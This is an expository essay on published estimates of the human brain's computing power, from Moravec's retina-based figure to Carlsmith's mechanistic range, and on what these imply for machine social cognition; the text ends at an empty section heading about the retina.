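# Estimates of the human brain's computing power and what they imply for machine social cognition

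## What is being measured and how social ability comes into it

An estimate of the human brain's computing power is a guess at how many elementary computing steps per second a machine would need to do what a brain does. People have made such guesses since at least the 1950s, including one by the mathematician John von Neumann that was published in 1958, after his death. They have often done so to forecast artificial intelligence, reasoning that machines with human abilities might follow once a brain's worth of computing is cheap. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated 100 trillion instructions per second. Joseph Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the published figures in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and found that they ranged from about a trillion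 operations per second to a number with forty-four digits. Some of that spread comes from ignorance about the brain, and much of the rest arises because people use the same term for the answers to different questions.

One thing the brain does is understand other people. The other half of the subject is whether an estimate of the whole brain's computing power helps predict when machines will be able to do this.

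### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Neurons are cells that pass electrical and chemical signals to one another. Each has a main body, branches called dendrites that mostly receive signals, and one long projection, the axon, that carries signals away. At rest, a neuron has a voltage of roughly −70 millivolts across its membrane. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down. If it rises to about −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, charged particles flow in, and the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike.

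The spike travels down the axon to its many endings, which meet other cells at junctions called synapses. The spike can release chemicals there that cross a narrow gap and shift the voltage of the receiving neuron, making it more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size and direction of this shift in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and Moravec thought synapses held most of the brain's memory. The brain also signals in other ways, such as through chemicals that diffuse across groups of cells and direct electrical links between neighbouring cells, but most estimates start from spikes and synapses.

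The human brain is usually estimated to have 86 billion neurons and about as many cells of other kinds. Roughly 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The total is less certain than its popularity suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that this sample supports only an average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and found 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group did the later count, still defended the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), answering the complaint about sample size by stressing how hard it is to work with brains after death. The disagreement hardly matters for estimates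 of computing power, since even the extremes differ by less than a factor of two.

Synapses are harder to count. Each neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 of them, which puts the total for the brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. They are a few hundred nanometres across, are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Any calculation that multiplies by the number of synapses therefore carries a tenfold uncertainty, in addition to any uncertainty about what a synapse computes.

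### Operations and orders of magnitude

An operation is one elementary step of computation, such as adding two numbers. What counts as elementary depends on who is counting. A programmer treats a multiplication as one step, while a chip designer treats it as a long series of simpler ones.

Most recent estimates count floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, with digits and an exponent. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Moravec used an older measure, MIPS, or million instructions per second, and estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. An instruction may do arithmetic, but it may also just move a number or compare two of them, so the units do not convert exactly. Carlsmith treats one of Moravec's calculations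 as about one FLOP, which is close enough given how imprecise these estimates are.

That precision is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. Carlsmith's preferred range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, spans four orders of magnitude. In 2020, an Nvidia V100 graphics processor cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the range runs from a tenth of one V100 to a thousand of them.

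Neurons do not perform floating-point arithmetic. They are noisy, and their behavior can depend on the exact timing of a signal or the chemistry around the cell. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) therefore describes any FLOP/s figure for a brain as a translation, and how to translate depends on what one wants to know.

### Four questions under one name

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that the human brain can perform, given the right software. By a task he means a specified relation between inputs and outputs. For example, a machine might read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, produce code that solves it, or read a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, write a review as good as an average referee's. For his purposes, it doesn't matter how the machine gets from input to output, whether it is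 conscious, or whether anyone owes it moral consideration. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 percent.

The computing power needed to copy the brain's workings depends on how much detail the copy has to keep. In their 2008 *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a model that tracks populations of neurons would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Their estimate for a model that follows the random behaviour of single molecules was 10⁴³ FLOP/s, as Carlsmith reports it. (*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives the roadmap's upper figure as 10³⁰, which is still fifteen orders of magnitude above the lower one.) Nobody knows which level of detail would be enough. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when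 Carlsmith wrote, no one had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations.

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to perform the brain's tasks, not to copy the brain itself. His figure works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons. He thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He had in mind efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons at a time.

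The smallest number of operations that could ever suffice is much harder to determine. Carlsmith explains why with an analogy. Suppose an engineer wants to build a brick bridge over a river that already has one. By counting the bricks in the old bridge, she can learn that, say, 100,000 are enough, but not how many are necessary, because a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, the brain is a working example, so studying it can show at most how many operations are sufficient.

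For some tasks, the gap between the sufficient number and the minimum is enormous. Moravec rates the brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second, but he puts a person's general ability to calculate at under a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one instruction per second. A machine running at one instruction per second could therefore match a person at arithmetic. The gap may be much smaller for other tasks. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected that the brain performs at least some tasks nearly optimally and that these tasks take up most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. If it is right, the gap is small for those tasks, though no one has shown whether following a conversation is one of them.

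To give the single figure that many readers want for the brain's "equivalent" computing power, we first have to say what is to be equal. If the old bridge is steel, the number of bricks it is equivalent to depends on whether we compare weight, cost or the traffic it can bear. The same difficulty arises with computers, even though engineers understand them completely. Carlsmith imagines a MOS 6502, a simple microprocessor, running the video game *Donkey Kong*, and asks how many FLOP/s it would take to play the game the way the chip does. One could imitate every transistor, or only the logic gates that the transistors form, or only the arithmetic that the gates carry out. Each choice gives a different number, and nothing about the chip itself determines which to use.

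Some papers still use a single figure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as one "brain-equivalent", but calls this a unit of reference and states that it does not imply that so much digital computing would reproduce a mind. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, is less careful. It cites Carlsmith for the statement that the brain "does the equivalent of" 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, although he warns repeatedly that he is not estimating an equivalent. The model then raises the figure by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is highly efficient. This is defensible, since engineers may well fail to find software as efficient as the brain's, but it turns the figure into a guess at how much computing the first systems that people manage to build will use. Carlsmith considers that quantity the most relevant one for forecasting, and he regards the method he gives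 most weight, counting the brain's signals, as less informative about it.

### Running, training and remembering

All these figures are speeds for running a finished system, and training one takes additional computation. In machine learning, training means adjusting a program's internal numbers over many examples until it performs well, which requires running the program many times. ResNet-152, a network that recognises images, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A computer could therefore be fast enough to run a humanlike program but far too slow to train one.

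In 1998, Moravec distinguished the computing power needed to train a robot's program from the power needed to run it. He expected large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to do the learning once. The manufacturer would then copy the result into every machine, whereas each animal has to learn for itself. His forecast date, however, was for the cheap computer that runs the program.

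Speed is also of little use to a machine that cannot store the numbers it needs or lacks the bandwidth to move them to the processor fast enough. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. Ten V100 chips reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith estimates that it would take about 3,000 to 30,000 of them to hold the brain's memory on the chips, if each synapse needs one byte of storage.

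Moravec thought that the brain's memory and speed matched the ratio typical of computers, about one megabyte for each MIPS. He assumed 100 trillion synapses at one byte each, which makes 100 million megabytes, and estimated the brain's speed at 100 million MIPS. The match is weaker than it looks because the byte was a round guess and 100 trillion is the low end of the synapse count. The high end would give the brain ten times as much memory as the ratio predicts for its speed. Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate, and he warns that his FLOP/s figures therefore don't directly show which actual computers would be sufficient.

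### Understanding other people

Social cognition means perceiving, understanding, predicting and responding to other people. It includes recognising a face, hearing that a voice has turned irritable, and knowing that a silence calls for an apology. One part of it, theory of mind, is attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others. The word "theory" can mislead, because most people do this all day without effort and could not say how.

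Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether children understand that other people can hold mistaken beliefs. In a well-known version, a child watches a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket. A child who gives that answer has predicted what Sally will do from a belief the child knows is false, while a child who says "the box" has only reported where the marble is. Sally's belief has to be false because, if the marble were still in the basket, a child could answer correctly from its location alone, without considering what Sally believes.

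The task fits Carlsmith's definition well enough, since it takes a scene and a question as input and produces a word as output. Taking part in a conversation also fits, though less neatly. When a task also needs a body, such as a face that can smile at the right moment, he counts only the brain's part. Computing power sufficient for everything the brain does must therefore be sufficient for its social work too. But a total for the whole brain doesn't show how much of that power goes to understanding people, or how anyone would write or train the software.

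In his paper, Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030 and placed social interaction among the last human abilities that computers would acquire. This raises the questions of whether his hardware estimate, or anyone's, is sound, what follows for AI if it is, and what a machine would be missing if it had that much computing power and still misread people. It might need more computing power, or it might lack something that people get from elsewhere, such as innate expectations about others or years of living among them. Machines with the computing power Moravec predicted now exist, so one can check whether social ability has come last.

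## Counting the signals that reach synapses

Carlsmith's preferred range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, comes from what he calls the mechanistic method. He counts the signals that the brain's cells send one another and estimates how many operations a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each. He can do this without knowing what the signals mean, which matters because neuroscientists can't yet say what most circuits deep in the brain do.

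The method assumes that whatever happens inside a neuron can influence what a person says or does only by changing the signals that leave the neuron. A program that received the same signals and sent the same ones out could therefore replace the neuron, even if it skipped most of the chemistry in between. If such programs replaced every cell that contributes to a task, together they should perform the task too.

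Carlsmith adds up the computation needed for ordinary signalling between neurons, for learning, and for any other signals between cells. Ordinary signalling consists of the effect of a spike when it reaches a synapse and what he calls a firing decision, the process that determines whether the receiving neuron fires its own spike.

### What a spike costs at a synapse

The cost at the synapses follows from one multiplication:

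operations per second = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each receives between 0.1 and 1 spike per second on average. Across the whole brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes would then reach synapses every second. At one FLOP per spike received, that equals 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

One FLOP is enough to model a spike's arrival at a synapse if the spike just shifts the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight, since the program can add that weight to a running total. Artificial neural networks use two operations per connection because they multiply the weight by the sending unit's activity before adding it. But researchers usually compare that activity to a firing rate, which a real neuron needs several spikes to convey. A single spike either arrives or doesn't, so the program doesn't need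 the multiplication.

The addition can also be less precise than an ordinary FLOP, which typically uses 32-bit numbers. Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough.

In a real synapse, each packet of chemicals has only a certain probability of release when a spike arrives, so the same spike can have a different effect each time. A program could imitate this with little computation by drawing a random number from a simple distribution, although the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that the brain might use the randomness in more complicated ways. A spike's effect also lasts for some milliseconds as channels in the receiving membrane open and then close, and whether two spikes reinforce each other depends on how much their effects overlap.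 The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar (2010) allowed 40 FLOP per spike for this time course. Carlsmith isn't sure what Sarpeshkar had in mind, but he sets his own high figure at 100 FLOP per spike to cover it and leave some room for things he may have missed. That raises the top of the range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

These estimates assume that a synapse needs no computation when no spike is arriving. Some simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With a time step of one millisecond, that means 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, each of which may take several FLOP. It's hard to see why a synapse would need updating when nothing has reached it and its weight isn't changing. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when spikes arrived. Still, the choice of method can change the estimate by several orders of magnitude.

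### How often neurons fire

Published estimates of this kind differ mainly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. Bostrom (1998) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second. Recordings from living animals suggest that neurons usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second, although they can fire 100 times a second and some fire faster.

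The neuroscientist Peter Lennie (2003) used the cortex's energy supply to estimate how often its neurons fire. After a spike, a neuron needs energy to pump back the charged particles that flowed across its membrane, so the energy available limits how many spikes the cortex can produce. Lennie estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. When he chose every assumption to minimize the energy needed per spike, the estimate rose only to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body does.

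Bostrom's rate is about 600 times Lennie's. Replacing it with Lennie's 0.16 lowers the result of Bostrom's formula from 2.5 × 10¹⁷ to 4 × 10¹⁴.

Many recordings show higher rates than Lennie's, but they may be biased upward because an electrode is more likely to pick up an active cell than a less active one. Shoham and colleagues (2005) cite an estimate that over 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent, and therefore easy to overlook. Carlsmith gives the energy argument the most weight and settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second.

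This makes an average of 100 very unlikely, but is weaker evidence against 5 or 10, which several of the neuroscientists he consulted were inclined to use. Lennie's calculation covers the cortex, which holds only about a fifth of the brain's neurons, so applying it to the rest is an extrapolation. An average of 10 would raise the top of the range for synapses to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Other estimates differ in what they count as well as in the rate. Von Neumann counted neurons, not synapses, and assumed each one receives about 14 distinct impressions per second. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (1996) started with 10¹⁴ bits per second but divided by 64, because a large computer of the time handled 64 bits in one operation. The inventor Ray Kurzweil allowed one calculation per signal in 1999 and a thousand in 2005, when he wanted an upper bound for a simulation that would capture someone's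 personality. The philosopher Paul Thagard (2002) treated the proteins inside neurons as processors. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989) multiplied the number of synapses by the rate of impulses. He also made an estimate from the energy a spike loses as it travels, which gave about 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second, a fifth of his other figure. The table shows their inputs and results as Carlsmith reports them.

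| Estimate | What the author counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann (1958) | 10¹⁰ neurons × 14 impressions per second | 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits per second |
| Merkle (1989) | 10¹⁵ synapses × 10 impulses per second | 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second |
| Freitas (1996) | 10¹³ synapses × 10 spikes per second, grouped into 64-bit words | about 10¹² operations per second |
| Bostrom (1998) | 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits | 10¹⁷ operations per second |
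| Kurzweil (1999) | 10¹⁴ connections × 200 calculations per second | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second |
| Thagard (2002) | Proteins inside neurons | 10²¹ calculations per second |
| Kurzweil (2005) | 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second × 1,000 calculations | 10¹⁹ calculations per second |
| Sarpeshkar (2010) | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 5 spikes per second × at least 50 FLOP | 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, as a lower bound |

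Several of these results agree to within a factor of ten, but that is weak evidence that they are right, because most of them come from the same multiplication with slightly different inputs. If counting spikes at synapses is a mistake, it affects all of those results.

### Firing decisions and learning

A neuron's inputs change from moment to moment, so a program may have to check at short intervals whether the neuron should fire. Firing decisions can therefore take more computation than the number of neurons would suggest. The brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons, but if the program checks each neuron 1,000 times a second and each synapse receives one spike a second or less, firing decisions and synapses require roughly equal amounts of computation.

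The number of FLOP needed for each check depends on how much of the neuron's behaviour the program models. A common rule in artificial neural networks is to add up the inputs, pass the sum on if it is positive and output zero if it isn't. Applying the rule to the sum takes about one FLOP. If the program does this every 10 milliseconds for 10¹¹ neurons, it needs 10¹³ FLOP/s. Izhikevich's model of a spiking neuron needs 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane, needs about 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

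Carlsmith uses the Hodgkin–Huxley figure as his high estimate because he thinks the model is more detailed than the task requires. Izhikevich argued that his two equations can reproduce the behaviour of the whole Hodgkin–Huxley family with about a hundredth of the computation. Paul Christiano pointed out that a program might not need to check a neuron every millisecond. It could collect the inputs over a longer interval and then calculate all the spikes the neuron would have produced.

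Simple models have had some success at predicting when real neurons fire. Gerstner and Naud (2009) report that one model correctly predicted 81.6 percent of the spikes of an inhibitory cell in a dish and 59.6 percent of those of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type in the cortex. However, the experimenters injected current directly into the cells, which bypassed whatever the dendrites would have done with incoming signals. It is also unclear how good these scores are. Carlsmith compares such predictions to predicting a conversation from statistics about volume, common sounds and turn-taking, which could work fairly well without producing a meaningful sentence.

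Better evidence comes from small circuits whose job is known. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives produce the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. Models no more complicated than Hodgkin–Huxley can reproduce these rhythms. Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated over 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit and found that very different settings can give almost the same output, so a program may not need to copy each synapse's strength exactly. Eve Marder, who studies these neurons, warned Carlsmith that most models still fail to capture how smoothly they move from one rhythm to another.

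Learning adds to the computation required, since picking up new skills is one of the brain's abilities. Under Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on either side of it, an update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. In gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, a program calculates how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. This roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Benna and Fusi (2016) proposed a more elaborate synapse, with several internal variables that change at different speeds so that new memories don't erase old ones. Carlsmith guesses very loosely that it takes between 2 and 30 times as much computation as a synapse with a single weight.

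Some forms of learning are too slow to add much to the estimate. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of the tiny spines on which many synapses sit appear or disappear over two weeks. Even if each such event took a lot of computation, the total would be small compared with that needed for the 10¹⁴ spikes arriving every second. Carlsmith therefore allows from less than 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which is within the range he had already set for the synapses.

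The estimates for synapses, firing decisions and learning are thus each roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Adding them would give 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, but Carlsmith considers that false precision. The three matching ranges also don't confirm one another, because he started from one FLOP per spike, noticed that a hundredfold allowance would cover most of the complications he knew of, and rounded aggressively.

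### How complicated a single neuron is

Dendrites carry signals to the cell body, where the neuron adds them up. The simplest models treat dendrites only as wires, but they can also produce their own spikes, and two inputs that arrive together on one branch can have a different effect from the same two on separate branches. Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded from the dendrites of living animals and found 5 to 10 times as many spikes there as in the cell bodies. Spikes use a lot of energy, so the dendritic ones presumably do something useful.

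Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the question, argued that because of their shape, dendrites can't add much to the computation required. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and its cell body adds them up and applies one threshold-like rule. If the rule takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own rule, for 110 FLOP. The cell body then adds the ten results and applies a final rule, for another 20 FLOP. The total is 1,120 FLOP, only 11 percent more, even though the neuron can now respond in more interesting ways. Because branches only merge on their way to the cell body, there can't be more branch points than inputs, so the total can rise by a factor of about 11 at most.

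The argument works if the program performs operations for every input at every step, but the formula for synapses counts operations only for inputs that receive a spike. If each of a neuron's 1,000 synapses receives one spike per second, the neuron receives about one spike per millisecond, which requires one FLOP. If the neuron had 100 branches and the program applied a 10-FLOP rule to each of them every millisecond, the branches would require 1,000 FLOP per millisecond. Across 10¹¹ neurons, this comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. Models that have fewer branches or apply the rule less often would need less.

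Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) found evidence that simulating a neuron takes much more computation. They fed random patterns of input to a detailed computer model of one large pyramidal cell, then trained artificial neural networks to predict the cell's voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond. They needed a seven-layer network to do this accurately. When they removed the currents that flow through NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the dendrite's voltage, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Most of the complexity therefore seems to come from these receptors and what they allow dendrites to do.

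Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps to predict one millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Multiplied by 10¹¹ neurons, this gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his range. This total may be too high because few of the brain's neurons are large pyramidal cells. About 50 billion are granule cells in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, and have comparatively few synapses. But counting only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex at the same rate still gives about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

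The better reply is that the seven-layer network is only the smallest the researchers found. They described its size as an upper bound, thought a smaller network could probably do the same job, and released their data so that others could look for one. The estimate for the whole brain would shrink in proportion, so a network that needed a thousandth of the computation would bring it down to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Reaching 10¹⁷ would take a 20,000-fold reduction. That is a large reduction, but the researchers had set a demanding standard by requiring millisecond timing, and the brain may often rely on how frequently a neuron fires instead.

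Predicting a system can take more computation than matching what it can do. Forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean the hurricane can do whatever the supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing whether the neuron's complexity is useful by teaching a single living pyramidal cell a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that this would succeed, but success would be strong evidence that the simple models are wrong. Carlsmith regards dendrites as probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions take, and the other results give me no reason to disagree.

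### Signals that bypass the synapse

The formula also leaves out the brain's other signals, such as peptides and gases that diffuse among cells and electrical signals that pass directly between cells through gap junctions. Glia, the brain's other main class of cells, are also involved in signalling. Mu and colleagues (2019) found that in zebrafish, glia called astrocytes track whether the animal's efforts are succeeding and change its behaviour when they aren't. If processes like these help to produce behaviour, a count of spikes at synapses looks incomplete.

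Carlsmith accepts that many signals besides those crossing synapses matter, including those involving peptides and glia, but doubts that they would add much to the number of operations. Peptides act slowly and are released rarely. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet. Peptides also tend to reach whole populations of cells, so a program could calculate one effect for the group, whereas synapses would need thousands of separate calculations. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so even if modeling each one took as many operations as modeling a neuron, the total would only double. Glia probably need fewer, since by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron.

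This reply is reasonable but not conclusive. A slow process can involve many interacting chemicals, and one astrocyte may influence about two million synapses. Gap junctions are fast, and a program might have to update them every millisecond. At that rate, they would have to be about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses to avoid accounting for most of the computation. Carlsmith relies largely on the fact that most computational neuroscientists treat these signals as secondary, which he acknowledges may be partly because spikes are easier to measure.

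### Whether neurons are the right thing to count

The estimate could also be far too high. Carlsmith illustrates this by applying the same method to a computer chip. An Nvidia V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This estimate is about 200,000 times too high because a single FLOP uses many transistors.

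Counting every signal that reaches a synapse may overestimate the computing power needed to match the brain. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) report that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Individual neurons are unreliable, so the brain may use many of them to represent one quantity and average out the noise. A digital computer could store that quantity once. Carlsmith writes that with more time he would have investigated this possibility first.

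He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough, partly because he finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger overall than those for higher ones. He gives low odds to a requirement above 10²¹ FLOP/s, partly because the brain's energy use physically limits how much computing it could do. Both are his own subjective judgments, and he trained as a philosopher. He consulted more than 30 experts, but warns that those who agreed to talk may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

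### Simulating brains at different levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gives estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, with 10¹⁸ for a network of spiking neurons and 10²⁵ for a model that includes the cell's metabolism. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to fall between those two models. That range still spans seven orders of magnitude, and the people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample.

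*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent a memory, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Carlsmith's figure is for a simulation in this sense, and an emulation may need much more computing power.

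Processing speed is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a mouse or human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts the requirements for a mouse at 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so its whole brain would need roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra processor can calculate that fast but holds only 288 gigabytes, so storing the simulation would take four to seven of them. Scaled up by the number of neurons alone, a human brain would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of these processors.

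When a brain simulation is divided among thousands of processors, each neuron's spike has to reach thousands of synapses, many of them stored on other machines. For each synapse, the receiving processor must fetch a weight from memory to perform a single addition. Moving the numbers can easily take longer than the arithmetic, which leaves processors idle. The brain largely avoids this because a synapse both stores the weight and applies it.

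Researchers have nonetheless run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics processors. These show that computers can handle the scale, but not that a network of such neurons would think. The simulated neurons are simplified, and the simulations can't reproduce the wiring of any actual person's brain, because nobody has mapped it. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre. It contains some 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked the reconstruction of only 104 of them.

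In May 2026, the Allen Institute, whose investigator Anton Arkhipov helped write the 2025 report, said that a human brain emulation was a few decades away and would likely need something like an entire data centre. It estimated that emulations of the fruit fly and larval zebrafish brains were three to eight years away. Models of the whole fly brain already predict how some neurons respond during feeding and grooming.

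Work on the worm *C. elegans* suggests that computing power isn't what holds brain simulation back. Even if each of the worm's 302 neurons needed the seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues, simulating them all would take about 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than a tenth of what one V100 provides. Researchers can now reproduce particular behaviours of the worm, but they still lack the measurements to determine how each cell responds. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that one complete model would help even with larger brains, because researchers could simplify it piece by piece to find out which details an animal can do without.

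## Scaling up from the retina and other imitated parts

The functional method starts from a program that already does the job of some part of the brain, measures how much computation the program uses, and multiplies by the ratio of the whole brain's size to that part's. It doesn't require any assumption about what a neuron or synapse computes. Moravec reached his estimate of 100 trillion instructions per second this way, starting from the retina.

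### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through intermediate cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell responds to one patch of the image and signals differences in brightness there, either between neighbouring points or from one moment to the next. Moravec therefore treated each signal as the detection of an edge or motion.

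He wrote vision programs for robots, and these needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. He assumed that the retina makes ten detections per second in each patch, since people stop seeing separate images at about that rate. The calculation is then:

1 million patches × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec put at 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying his figure of 1,000 MIPS for the retina by this ratio gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain.

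The rate of ten per second is open to question, because people can notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second, but using 50 would raise the result only fivefold. The scaling factor matters far more. Carlsmith collected several ways of comparing the brain with the retina, and their results differ by a factor of a thousand.

| What is compared | Brain divided by retina | Whole brain, operations per second |
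|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² |

Moravec later gave the retina's weight as 0.02 grams, while Sarpeshkar estimated 0.4 grams, and this difference accounts for most of the spread in the first row. Scaling by neuron count gives the lowest result. The brain has 86 billion neurons, 860 times the retina's 100 million, so the same estimate for the retina implies just under 10¹² operations per second for the brain.

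Anders Sandberg preferred to scale by neuron count rather than volume because the retina and the brain differ in structure. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, and that evolution can shrink neurons without changing the total energy and materials needed. On this view, the number of neurons is a poor guide to how much computation a piece of tissue does.

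Moravec's figures imply about 10 instructions per second for a neuron in the retina and 1,000 for an average neuron in the brain. That hundredfold difference may be reasonable, depending on what the extra tissue around each brain neuron does. Sarpeshkar lists about a billion synapses in the retina, or ten per neuron, compared with at least 1,000 per neuron in the brain. If these counts are right, and if synapses do much of the computing, the difference is reasonable and 10¹⁴ instructions per second is a better estimate for the brain than 10¹². But Carlsmith could not tell where Sarpeshkar's number came from.

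### The chess comparison

In 1997, the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Its specialised chips processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency, and took the close match as support for the retina calculation. He added in *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a summary of a chapter from his book, that hardly anyone else could manage this efficiency.

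Moravec's comparison of Kasparov with Deep Blue is weak evidence for his brain estimate because nobody measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got the figure of one thirtieth by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the estimate he was trying to check, and then judged that the answer sounded right. If the brain's figure were 10¹⁷, Kasparov's efficiency would be about one in 33,000, which is also plausible because the brain did not evolve to play chess.

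If the human brain's computing power were 10¹², Deep Blue would have been three times as powerful as Kasparov's whole brain. Even that is possible, because Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of move sequences, while a human player considers very few. The match is therefore compatible with every figure in the table and with much higher ones.

### What the retina does besides detecting edges

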